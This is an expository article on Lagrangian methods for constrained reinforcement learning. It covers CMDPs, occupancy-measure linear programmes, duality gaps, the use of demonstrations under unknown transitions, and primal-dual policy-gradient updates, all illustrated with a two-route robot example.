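# Learning safe policies with Lagrangian methods from demonstrations and unknown transitions

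## Constrained decision problems, demonstrations and unknown transitions

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm under a stated limit. For example, a walking robot should cover ground without falling too often, and a power grid controller should run the grid cheaply and keep it stable. Nobody can tell the program, or learner, in advance how its actions will change the world, so it improves by acting and recording what happens. Often it also has recordings of an expert doing the same task. Lagrangian methods are widely used for these problems. They replace the limit with a penalty on harm, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust the multiplier and the learner's behaviour together.

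### States, costs and limits

Step-by-step decisions are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the learner takes an action a in state s, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by the policy's probability of the action taken and the transition probability to the next state. The learner chooses the policy but can't observe the transition probabilities directly, only trajectories sampled using them.

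A policy's return is its expected total reward,

J_R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a further number to each state and action, a cost c(s, a) for unsafe events. Expected total cost J_C(π) has the same formula with c in place of r, and the problem is to

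maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. A task with several kinds of harm has one cost function and one limit for each.

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and one chapter covers flow and service in a queue. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning adopted the definition almost unchanged. For example, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in the form above.

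A robot has two routes to its destination. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but meets a hazard with probability 0.2, which incurs a cost of 1. The slow route earns 4 and never meets the hazard. Expected cost must not exceed 0.1, and the learner does not know the hazard probability. If the robot takes the fast route in a share x of runs, its expected return is 10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x and its expected cost is 0.2x. The limit therefore allows x up to 0.5. Return rises with x, so the best policy chooses each route with probability 0.5 and earns 7 on average. A robot restricted to a single route would have to take the slow one and would earn 4.

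### Why a limit is not a penalty

No penalty on cost singles out the right policy in this example. Suppose an engineer drops the constraint, subtracts a penalty w from the reward for every unit of cost, and trains the robot as an ordinary MDP. The fast route is worth 10 − 0.2w on average and the slow one 4. At w = 29 the fast route is worth 4.2, so the robot always goes fast and incurs twice the permitted cost. At w = 31 it is worth 3.8, so the robot always goes slow and forgoes 3 units of return. At exactly 30 every value of x scores the same, so the reward gives no reason to choose 0.5 over 0 or 1. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an essay built largely on Altman's book, calls the belief that some penalty would single out the right policy "the scalarization fallacy". A Lagrange multiplier is the same kind of weight and has the same problem, but a Lagrangian method keeps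 adjusting it in response to measured cost.

The tipping point of 30 is also specific to this problem. If the fast route earned 16 instead of 10, the tipping point would be 60. The limit of 0.1 would stay the same, because it means that the hazard may occur in at most one run in ten.

Suitable penalty weights become much harder to find as requirements are added. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent, with video games in mind, to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each penalty weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced a compliant agent, and many also did the task well. With marker and lava together,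 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that was both compliant and good at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 did. Seven values per weight is a coarse grid, so good combinations may exist between the points, but an engineer would still have to find them.

More recently, Spoor and colleagues trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight standard safety tasks and found that the best weight depended heavily on the task. Even a weight picked from such a sweep is only approximately right. On two of the four navigation tasks, new policies trained with the fixed weight chosen for a cost limit of 10 had average costs of 11.4 and 11.9.

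A fixed penalty also keeps rewarding caution after the requirement is met. Spoor and colleagues, following earlier work on safety benchmarks, describe safety requirements as saturating, meaning that once cost is below the threshold, reducing it further does not count as making the system safer. Unlike a fixed penalty, the CMDP has this property.

Someone still has to choose d, and Roy and colleagues concede that intuition is a poor guide when the cost is an arbitrary score. They therefore use costs that are 1 when a specified behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. J_C is then the frequency of that behaviour, up to a known scaling factor, so a designer can specify d as a rate.

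### The problem as a linear programme

The quantities J_R and J_C look like complicated functions of the policy, because changing an action early on changes every state that comes later. They become simple after a change of variables. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair:

μ(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ], summing over the steps t,

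where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. Some authors multiply by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to one, as in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025). Return is then Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) and cost is Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a), summing over all pairs. Both are linear in μ.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits to a state must equal the visits that start there plus the visits that flow in from elsewhere. Writing ρ(s) for the probability of starting in s, the whole problem becomes:

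- maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to the cost limit, Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d
- subject to flow, for every state s: Σₐ μ(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′), where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′)
- and μ(s, a) ≥ 0 throughout.

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. Dividing μ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives the policy π(a | s). Considering policies that depend only on the current state loses nothing, because every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as one of them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this in a few lines from the flow equations.

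In an ordinary MDP, a planner can work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state, because the best continuation from a state does not depend on how the learner got there. This backward induction fails when total cost is limited, because how much risk the policy can take in one state depends on how much it takes in the others. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) gives this failure as the reason for using linear programming instead.

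All of it presupposes known transition probabilities, a condition that *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) attaches explicitly to the method. The objective and the cost limit contain only r and c. P appears in the flow equations and nowhere else, and those are the equations that a learner without P cannot write down. For the robot, treat the hazard as a state of its own and leave out discounting, since a run is over in two steps. There are three unknowns: μ(fast), μ(slow) and μ(hazard). The programme is

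maximise 10 μ(fast) + 4 μ(slow), subject to μ(hazard) ≤ 0.1, μ(fast) + μ(slow) = 1 and μ(hazard) = 0.2 μ(fast).

The learner can write every line of this except the last equation, because it does not know the 0.2. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, study a learner that also does not know the rewards or costs and has only the trajectories from its own runs. An unknown cost function is less of a problem than unknown transitions, since an error in it affects the cost assigned to a visit, while an error in P changes which visits the learner believes are possible. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Markov Decision Process Using Linear Programming* (2023) points out that the learner has to optimise over the set of valid occupancy measures without knowing that set.

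One way round it is to replace the missing equation with a range. Suppose 45 trips on the fast route have ended in the hazard 9 times. The estimate is 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.32. The learner can then count triples of state, action and next state, treat the unknown flow into the hazard as one more variable, and require

0.08 μ(fast) ≤ μ(hazard) ≤ 0.32 μ(fast).

These conditions are still linear. The answer now depends on which end of the range the learner uses. If it assumes the most favourable value, the fast route looks safe enough to take every time, and the true expected cost is 0.2. If it assumes the worst value, it takes the fast route in about 31% of runs and earns 5.9. Efroni and colleagues build one of their algorithms on the favourable choice. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) also solves linear programmes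 over such a confidence set, both for an optimistic search and to find the highest cost that a fixed policy could incur.

### Why the best policy is random

In an ordinary MDP, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. The robot's coin toss shows that this can fail under a constraint. This happens because the possible occupancy measures in the linear programme form a solid with flat faces, and a linear objective always has a best point at one of the solid's corners. Without a cost limit, these corners correspond to deterministic policies. A cost limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners on the cut. For the robot, x can then range only from 0 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1, and the new corner at 0.5 is a mixture.

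The policy needs little randomness, however. A corner of the feasible set has at most as many non-zero entries as the programme has rows, and there is one row for each state and one for each limit. Every state the policy visits needs at least one non-zero entry, so with n limits at most n entries remain for additional actions. For example, a robot with a thousand states and one safety limit needs to randomise in at most one state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a version of this result for problems with infinitely many states, and *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that under long-run average costs, too, K constraints never require randomising in more than K states.

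Some applications cannot tolerate any randomness in the policy. The 2020 essay mentions websites and autonomous cars, where random decisions are hard to explain or take responsibility for afterwards. But banning randomness cuts the robot's return from 7 to 4. In general, even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case.

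A constraint can also make the best choice in one state depend on how often runs start in another. The essay gives an example, restated here with a cost limit of 0, that has two starting states, left and right, and counts only the first step. From the left, moving right earns 1 and costs 1, while staying put earns and costs nothing. From the right, the only action earns 1 and reduces cost by 1. If 60% of runs start on the left, the best policy stays put there with probability 1/3. If 75% do, the probability rises to 2/3, because fewer runs start on the right to offset the cost of moving from the left. A CMDP may therefore have no single policy that is best for every mix of starting states, whereas an ordinary MDP has one.

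### What demonstrations can supply

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an expert carrying out the task. Suppose an expert made the robot's trip 100 times and went fast on 45 of them. The expert's return is 4 + 6 × 0.45 = 6.7 and the expected cost is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, just inside the limit. Recordings like these can provide behaviour to copy, a policy known to be safe, and evidence about an unwritten constraint.

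The most direct way to use demonstrations is to copy them. A robot that copies the expert by going fast 45% of the time incurs the same cost of 0.09, without learning that the hazard probability is 0.2. It also copies the expert's caution, so it gets a reward of 6.7 when 7 was available. Copying also gives the robot no guidance when the task changes. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that has recordings of drivers turning left and right but must now go straight.

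A learner can start from a policy known to be safe and fall back on it. Several safe policies are more useful together because expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so any mixture of policies that each respect the limit also respects it. Lindner and colleagues use this to construct a set of safe policies from a few safe experts, without knowing the transition probabilities or the experts' rewards. A finite set of recordings, however, gives only an estimate of a policy's cost. If the hazard struck in 9 of the expert's 100 runs, the standard error on the average cost is about 0.03, so the recordings alone cannot distinguish a true cost of 0.09 from one of 0.11. The recordings include 45 trips on the fast route, which help narrow the range for that route's unknown hazard probability of 0.2, but they contain no information about actions the expert never took.

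The expert's choices are informative even if the recordings leave out the costs. An expert who takes a reward of 4 over a reward of 10 in more than half of all runs is presumably avoiding something, and a learner can try to infer what. Inferring a reward function and then maximising it is the wrong approach, as Lindner and colleagues prove. Any reward function under which going fast 45% of the time is optimal must value the two routes equally. Going fast every time is then also optimal, at a cost of 0.2. The inferred problem allows this unsafe policy because the expert chooses randomly and the problem includes no cost limit.

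### Expected cost and the single run

J_C is an average over runs, each of which costs either 0 or 1. The best policy sends the robot into the hazard in one run out of ten, so over ten runs the robot has about a 65% chance of hitting it at least once, even though the policy satisfies the limit. The average also doesn't reflect how the harm is spread. A cost of 1 in a tenth of all runs and a cost of 100 in a thousandth of them satisfy the same limit. The frequency limits of Roy and colleagues have this gap too, since an agent that stays off the lava 99% of the time overall might spend one whole run in a hundred on it.

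Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) measured the gap in *Sauté RL*. In their Car Goal task, a simulated car must reach a goal next to an unsafe area, and every time step inside the area adds to the cost. They set the limit at the average cost of an unconstrained learner, about 20 on this task. The learners below all use TRPO, a standard algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy. A 90% quantile of 51 means that one run in ten had a cost of 51 or more.

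| Method (Sootla and colleagues, Car Goal) | Return | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a limit | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| Lagrangian, multiplier set by a PID controller | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Both Lagrangian learners brought the mean cost below 20 but barely changed the bad runs. The learner with a PID controller, a feedback rule for adjusting the multiplier, had the lower mean of the two, but its worst one per cent of runs had a higher cost than with no limit. These figures come from data gathered during training, while policies were still changing, so they describe the training process better than a finished policy. But Sootla and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested saved policies on other tasks. On a double pendulum, the learners with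 an average constraint protected safety from some starting positions but neglected it from others. This is the trade between starting states described above, and it occurred even though the dynamics had no randomness.

Their own method adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so that the policy can depend on how much is left, and replaces the reward with a heavy penalty once the budget is used up. The aim is to keep almost every run within the limit. On Car Goal this reduced the return only slightly, though a mean of 0.22 with a 99% quantile of zero implies that fewer than one run in a hundred still went badly. The loss of return is larger in other problems. If the two-route robot had to keep every run under a cost of 0.1, it could never take the fast route, and its return would fall from 7 to 4.

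## How a Lagrange multiplier replaces the constraint

A Lagrangian method moves the cost limit into the objective. The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The bracket is the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit, and the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of excess. A policy whose expected cost is below the limit gets a bonus at the same rate. A problem with several limits has one multiplier and one such term for each limit.

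For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is the expected total of an altered reward, r − λc, plus the constant λd. Maximising it over policies is therefore an ordinary MDP problem, which a learner can solve from trajectories without knowing the transition probabilities. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give this as a main advantage over the linear programme, which also becomes unmanageable when there are many states and actions.

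The best value of the Lagrangian at each price is the dual function,

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

For any λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least the best return of any safe policy. The best safe policy has a cost of at most d, so the term −λ(J_C − d) is zero or positive, and the policy's Lagrangian is at least its return. D(λ) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, so it is at least as large. This result, called weak duality, holds for any problem. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest upper bound on the return of a safe policy. The duality gap is the difference between that bound and the constrained optimum, and strong duality means that the gap is zero.

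For each policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ. D is the highest of these lines at each λ, so D is convex, and a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. This is true however complicated the policies are. The search over λ involves only one number per constraint, even if a policy has millions of parameters.

### The price in the two-route example

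For a robot that takes the fast route in a share x of runs, the Lagrangian is

L(x, λ) = 4 + 6x − λ(0.2x − 0.1) = 4 + 0.1λ + (6 − 0.2λ)x.

When λ is below 30, the coefficient of x is positive, so the best choice is x = 1 and the dual function is 10 − 0.1λ. When λ is above 30, the best choice is x = 0 and the dual function is 4 + 0.1λ. The dual function therefore falls from 10 at λ = 0 to a minimum of 7 at λ = 30, which equals the true optimum, and then rises.

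The slope of the dual function D at a given λ is d minus the cost of the best policy for that λ. At λ = 20 the robot always goes fast, at a cost of 0.2, so the slope is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. A learner can therefore tell whether to raise or lower λ by measuring the cost of its policy, without computing D. At λ = 30 the function has a kink and no single slope. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) avoids kinks by adding entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness in the policy, which makes the dual function differentiable everywhere.

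The multiplier of 30 is also the rate at which the robot's best return rises as the limit loosens. With a limit d between 0 and 0.2, the robot can go fast in a share 5d of runs and earn 4 + 30d, so loosening the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would raise its best return by 0.3, or 30 per unit of cost. Economists call this rate a shadow price, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) interprets the multiplier the same way in constrained reinforcement learning. Once d exceeds 0.2, the limit no longer restricts the robot and its shadow price is zero.

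### Why the gap is zero

The example is easy because return and cost are both linear in x. In longer tasks they are not linear in the policy's action probabilities. Suppose a robot passes two junctions. A left turn at either one ends the run, and two right turns earn a reward of 1. The policy that always turns right earns 1 and the policy that always turns left earns 0. The policy halfway between them, which turns right with probability 1/2 at each junction, earns 1/4 on average, whereas a concave objective would give at least 1/2. The standard guarantee of a zero duality gap for concave objectives therefore does not apply.

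Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is still zero, for continuous as well as finite sets of states and actions. Altman's book already contained the result for finite problems. The 2019 theorem assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires some policy to keep every cost strictly below its limit. The proof examines how v(d), the highest return of any policy whose expected cost is at most d, changes with the limit d.

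The first premise is that return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, the table of discounted visits from the previous section. The second is that occupancy measures form a convex set, so a weighted average of two of them is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Tossing a weighted coin once at the start of the run and following the chosen policy to the end produces this average. Dividing the average visits to each state-action pair by the visits to that state then gives an equivalent policy that needs no initial coin toss. In the example with two junctions, tossing a fair coin between "always right" and "always left" has a return of 1/2. The equivalent policy turns right with probability 1/2 at the first junction and always turns right at the second, because only the "always right" policy gets there.

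It follows that v is concave, meaning that each further unit of permitted cost adds no more return than the one before. An even mixture of the best policies for two limits has a cost no higher than the average of the limits, and its return is the average of the two policies' returns. The best policy for the average limit must have at least that return.

At any point on a concave curve one can draw a straight line that touches the curve there and nowhere runs below it. Let λ* be the slope of this line at the actual limit d. A policy π cannot earn more than v at its own cost, and v lies on or below the line, so

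J_R(π) ≤ v(d) + λ*(J_C(π) − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ v(d) for every policy π, so D(λ*) ≤ v(d). Weak duality gives D(λ*) ≥ v(d). Therefore D(λ*) = v(d).

Slater's condition ensures that the line is not vertical. The condition fails, for example, in a one-step task where the learner picks an effort a between 0 and 1, receives reward a and incurs cost a², under a cost limit of 0. Only a = 0 is safe, and its reward is 0. For λ ≥ 1/2 the dual function is 1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but does not reach it at any finite λ. This cannot happen with finitely many states and actions, because v then consists of straight segments. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) therefore derives strong duality for the finite case directly from the duality of linear programmes. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward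 CMDPs* (2026) extends the result to long-run average rewards in finite problems where, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, each state is reachable from every other, assuming only that some policy meets the limit.

### Restricting the class of policies

The proof also assumes that the learner may use any randomized policy. If the robot may use only deterministic policies, its best safe return is 4. The dual function does not change, because one of the two pure routes attains the maximum at every value of the multiplier. Its minimum is still 7, so there is a gap of 3. The dual problem in effect still allows mixtures of the two routes. Its minimum is the height, at the cost limit, of a straight line from the slow route (cost 0, return 4) to the fast one (cost 0.2, return 10), even though no permitted policy lies between them.

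Neural networks restrict the class less severely. Paternain and colleagues measure the richness of a class by a number ε. For every possible policy, the class must contain one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. If return and cost are scaled by 1 − γ, so that they are averages per step, the minimum of the dual function over the class lies below the true optimum by at most

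(B_R + λ_ε B_C) ε / (1 − γ).

Here B_R and B_C are the largest magnitudes of the reward and cost in a single step, and λ_ε is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. The division by 1 − γ appears because small differences in action lead to different states later. Paternain and colleagues give the same expression for unscaled totals, but their own lemma on occupancy measures then gives a further factor of 1/(1 − γ).

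The bound shrinks to zero as ε does, but it is loose at common discount factors. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it equals B_R + λ_ε B_C, which exceeds the largest possible average reward. Paternain and colleagues also concede that commonly used networks are often not rich in this sense, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. For example, a bell curve over steering angles cannot put half its weight on a route to the left of an obstacle, half on a route to the right and none on the obstacle.

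They tested the theory on a grid with two bridges, the shorter of which was unsafe. The agent earned 10 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every step elsewhere, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they used a shortest-path algorithm to find the exact best policy for each value of the multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took only a single gradient step on the policy between multiplier updates, the gap shrank more slowly. They then made the policy coarser by forcing groups of neighbouring cells to share the same action probabilities. The gap grew with group size, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

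### Safety under a whole set of transition models

To be cautious, one might require the policy to stay within the cost limit under every transition model consistent with the data. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the worst case separately for return and for cost, and shows that the duality gap can then be positive.

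The counterexample has two states, called home and away here. At home, the agent can stay or try to leave, which succeeds with probability q, where q can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. From away, it always returns home on the next step. The reward is 1 for each step at home, and the constraint requires a minimum discounted time away. With γ = 0.5, discounted time at home and away adds up to 2, so requiring at least 0.1 away is equivalent to assigning a cost of 1 to each step at home and limiting the discounted total to 1.9. Return and cost then both equal discounted time at home, but the worst case for return is q = 0.75, when the agent spends the least time there, and the worst case for cost is q = 0.25, when it spends the most.

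| Probability of choosing to leave | Worst-case return | Worst-case cost (limit 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.421 | 1.727 | 1.900 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 1.778 |

The best safe policy chooses to leave with probability 0.421 and earns 1.727. The dual function reaches its minimum of 1.755 at λ of about 2.45, which leaves a gap of 0.027. These values use the formulas of Ma and colleagues with a requirement of 0.1. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for a requirement of 1, but that version has no safe policy because no policy can guarantee more than 2/9 of a unit of time away.

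Only the convexity premise fails. Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start of each run. With probability 0.55 it stays home for the whole run, and with probability 0.45 it always tries to leave. Its worst-case cost is exactly 1.9 and its worst-case return is 1.755, which matches the dual value. In an ordinary CMDP, some policy based only on the current state would do as well as the coin toss. Here that policy depends on the unknown q: it leaves with probability 0.373 if q is 0.75 and with probability 0.421 if q is 0.25. A single policy has to cover both cases, and leaving with probability 0.373 breaks the limit when q is 0.25. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality for robust problems in 2024 by allowing such a coin toss between deterministic policies at the start of each run.

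The gap of 0.027 is less than 2% of the optimum, so the counterexample shows that duality can fail but not that the gap can be large. Some robust problems have no gap. If the two-route robot must stay within its limit for every hazard probability between 0.08 and 0.32, its worst-case cost is 0.32x, which is still linear, and the dual minimum equals the true robust optimum of about 5.9. The robot makes only one choice per run, so how often it faces that choice does not depend on the hazard probability. Ma and colleagues nonetheless drop the multiplier. Their algorithm improves the return while the constraints hold and switches to reducing the cost when one fails.

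### Costs that do not add up

Linearity fails when the limit applies to something other than an expected total. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) considers a limit on the highest cost along a trajectory and reports that the duality gap can be positive even in a two-state MDP, and even under Slater's condition.

The two-route example shows how this happens. Suppose the highest cost the robot could incur must not exceed 0.1. Any use of the fast route makes that highest cost 1, so the best safe return is 4, from always going slow. The slow route also satisfies Slater's condition because its highest cost is 0. With a multiplier of λ, the Lagrangian is 10 − 0.9λ for always going fast and 4 + 0.1λ for always going slow. The two are equal at λ = 6, where the dual function reaches its minimum of 4.6, so the gap is 0.6. Mixing the routes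 no longer averages their costs, since a robot that goes fast in one run out of a thousand has the same highest cost as one that always does.

A designer can sometimes replace such a requirement with an additive one. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019), the agent does not know the transition probabilities and must stay inside a safe region for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability of ever leaving the region is at most the expected number of steps outside it, which is a sum over steps. Limiting that number to δ therefore guarantees that the original requirement is met and restores the zero gap. The substitute can be much stricter than the original, because a run that spends 50 steps outside the region counts 50 times instead of once.

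### How large the multiplier can be

Slater's condition also limits the size of the multiplier. Let π̄ be a policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a slack s > 0. Under strong duality the optimum J_R(π*) equals D(λ*), and D(λ*) is at least the Lagrangian of π̄, which is J_R(π̄) + λ*s. Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π̄)) / s.

When there are several limits, the same argument bounds the sum of the multipliers, and s is the smallest slack. If the average reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most 1 and the bound becomes 1/s, which is the form *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses.

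A learner does not know the best safe return, but it can use any upper bound on it. For the robot, 10 is an upper bound because no route earns more. The slow route earns 4 with a slack of 0.1, so λ* is at most (10 − 4)/0.1 = 60. The expert from the previous section earns 6.7 at a cost of 0.09, which leaves a slack of only 0.01 and gives a bound of (10 − 6.7)/0.01 = 330. With the true optimum of 7 in place of 10, both policies would give exactly 30. Using 10 overestimates the optimum by 3, and dividing that error by the slack adds 30 to the first bound and 300 to the second. An expert who works close to the cost limit therefore gives a loose bound on λ*, even though it is a good policy to copy. The expert's 100 recorded runs are also too few to establish that its slack is positive.

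Chen and colleagues use the bound to keep the multiplier in a fixed range during learning, and their convergence proof depends on that range. This also keeps the rewards and costs that the policy learns from bounded. Without Slater's condition, there may be no such range. For example, if the robot's limit were 0, every multiplier from 30 upwards would minimise the dual function. A later section covers limits that no policy can meet.

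### What the right price leaves undecided

At λ = 30, as with a fixed penalty of 30, every policy scores the same, including the unsafe one that always takes the fast route. Chen and colleagues point out that, in general, a policy can maximise the Lagrangian at the best multiplier without solving the constrained problem. To solve that problem, the policy must also keep its cost within the limit, and that cost must equal the limit whenever the multiplier is positive. For the robot, only x = 0.5 satisfies both conditions.

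The tie is unavoidable whenever the best policy within the limit must be random. With the multiplier fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic solution, so a random policy can be optimal only if it ties with deterministic ones. If the learner raises the multiplier whenever its measured cost is above 0.1 and lowers it whenever the cost is below, the multiplier will settle near 30, but the best policy will keep switching between always fast and always slow.

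## Learning the policy and the multiplier from sampled trajectories

A learner can tell whether to raise or lower the multiplier by averaging the costs of sampled trajectories. Policy gradient methods use sampled trajectories alone to estimate how changing the policy affects return and cost. They don't require knowing the transition probabilities, even though these determine how changing one action alters which states come later.

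### Why the gradient needs no transition model

Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and write the policy as π_θ. The probability of a trajectory τ is

p_θ(τ) = ρ(s₀) × π_θ(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π_θ(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log p_θ(τ) = log ρ(s₀) + Σ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

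The next step is to take the gradient, which is the rate at which each term changes with θ. The starting and transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's own terms remain:

∇ log p_θ(τ) = Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ).

Expected cost is the sum of p_θ(τ) C(τ) over all trajectories, where C(τ) is the total cost of a trajectory. Since ∇p_θ = p_θ ∇ log p_θ, its gradient is

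∇J_C = E[ C(τ) Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

This is the likelihood-ratio gradient. The right-hand side is an average over trajectories, so the learner can estimate it by running the policy, computing the bracket for each run and taking the mean. The transition probabilities affect how often each trajectory occurs, but the learner doesn't need to know them. Replacing C(τ) with the total reward R(τ) gives the gradient of the return, and replacing it with R(τ) − λC(τ) gives the gradient of the Lagrangian.

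Some discounted problems never end, so a complete run can't be recorded. In their work on staying inside a safe region, Paternain and colleagues instead draw the length of each run at random. If a run continues with probability γ after every step, it reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the undiscounted total over a run has the same expected value as the discounted total over an endless one.

For the two-route robot, let the probability of going fast be the logistic function x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that θ = 0 gives x = 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − x = 0.5 after a fast run and −x = −0.5 after a slow one. Only fast runs that meet the hazard have a cost. They make up a tenth of all runs, and each contributes its cost times the gradient of the log-probability, 1 × 0.5, so the average over all runs is 0.05. Direct calculation gives the same answer, since J_C = 0.2x and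 x rises by x(1 − x) = 0.25 per unit of θ, so the gradient of J_C is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The robot can estimate this gradient by averaging over its runs, without knowing that a fast run meets the hazard with probability 0.2.

However, the estimate from a single run is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.15, three times the gradient. Averaging over 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.015. The gradient estimate for the return is also noisy. A fast run gives an estimate of 10 × 0.5 = 5 and a slow run gives 4 × (−0.5) = −2, while the true gradient is 1.5.

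Subtracting a constant baseline from the total can reduce the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average, because the expected gradient of the log-probability is zero. If the robot subtracts its average return of 7, a fast run gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and a slow run gives (−3) × (−0.5) = 1.5, so the noise in the return gradient disappears. Subtracting the average cost of 0.1 only reduces the standard deviation of the cost gradient from 0.15 to 0.14. The remaining noise comes from the hazard, which affects only some fast runs, and no baseline can predict which ones. At λ = 30, this noise is multiplied by 30 in the gradient of the Lagrangian, even though that gradient's true value is zero.

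### The primal-dual loop

In longer tasks the baseline has to depend on the state. Learners therefore train a critic, usually a neural network, to predict the total reward or cost still to come from each state. An algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together is an actor-critic method, with the policy as the actor. A typical primal-dual method repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy many times and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
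2. Average the total rewards and the total costs over the runs to estimate J_R and J_C.
3. Fit one critic to the rewards that followed each state and another to the costs that followed it.
4. For each action, compute the reward advantage A_R, the amount by which the reward that followed exceeded the critic's prediction, and the cost advantage A_C in the same way. Move θ a small step along the average of (A_R − λA_C) ∇ log π_θ(a | s).
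5. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(estimated J_C − d)), where η is the multiplier's step size.

The maximum in the last step keeps λ from becoming negative, since a negative λ would reward the learner for incurring cost. The sign in front of η is easy to get wrong. One of the two algorithms in Paternain and colleagues' paper reverses it, so copying that line would lower the penalty whenever the policy was too dangerous.

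Suppose the robot has x = 0.5, λ = 20 and η = 10, and meets the hazard in 13 of 100 runs. Step 5 raises λ to 20 + 10 × 0.03 = 20.3. The true cost at x = 0.5 is exactly 0.1, so this increase is entirely due to sampling noise. Reducing the standard error of the average cost from 0.03 to 0.01 would take 900 runs. With η = 1,000, the same 13 hazards would raise λ from 20 to 50, and the best route at λ = 50 is the slow one instead of the fast one.

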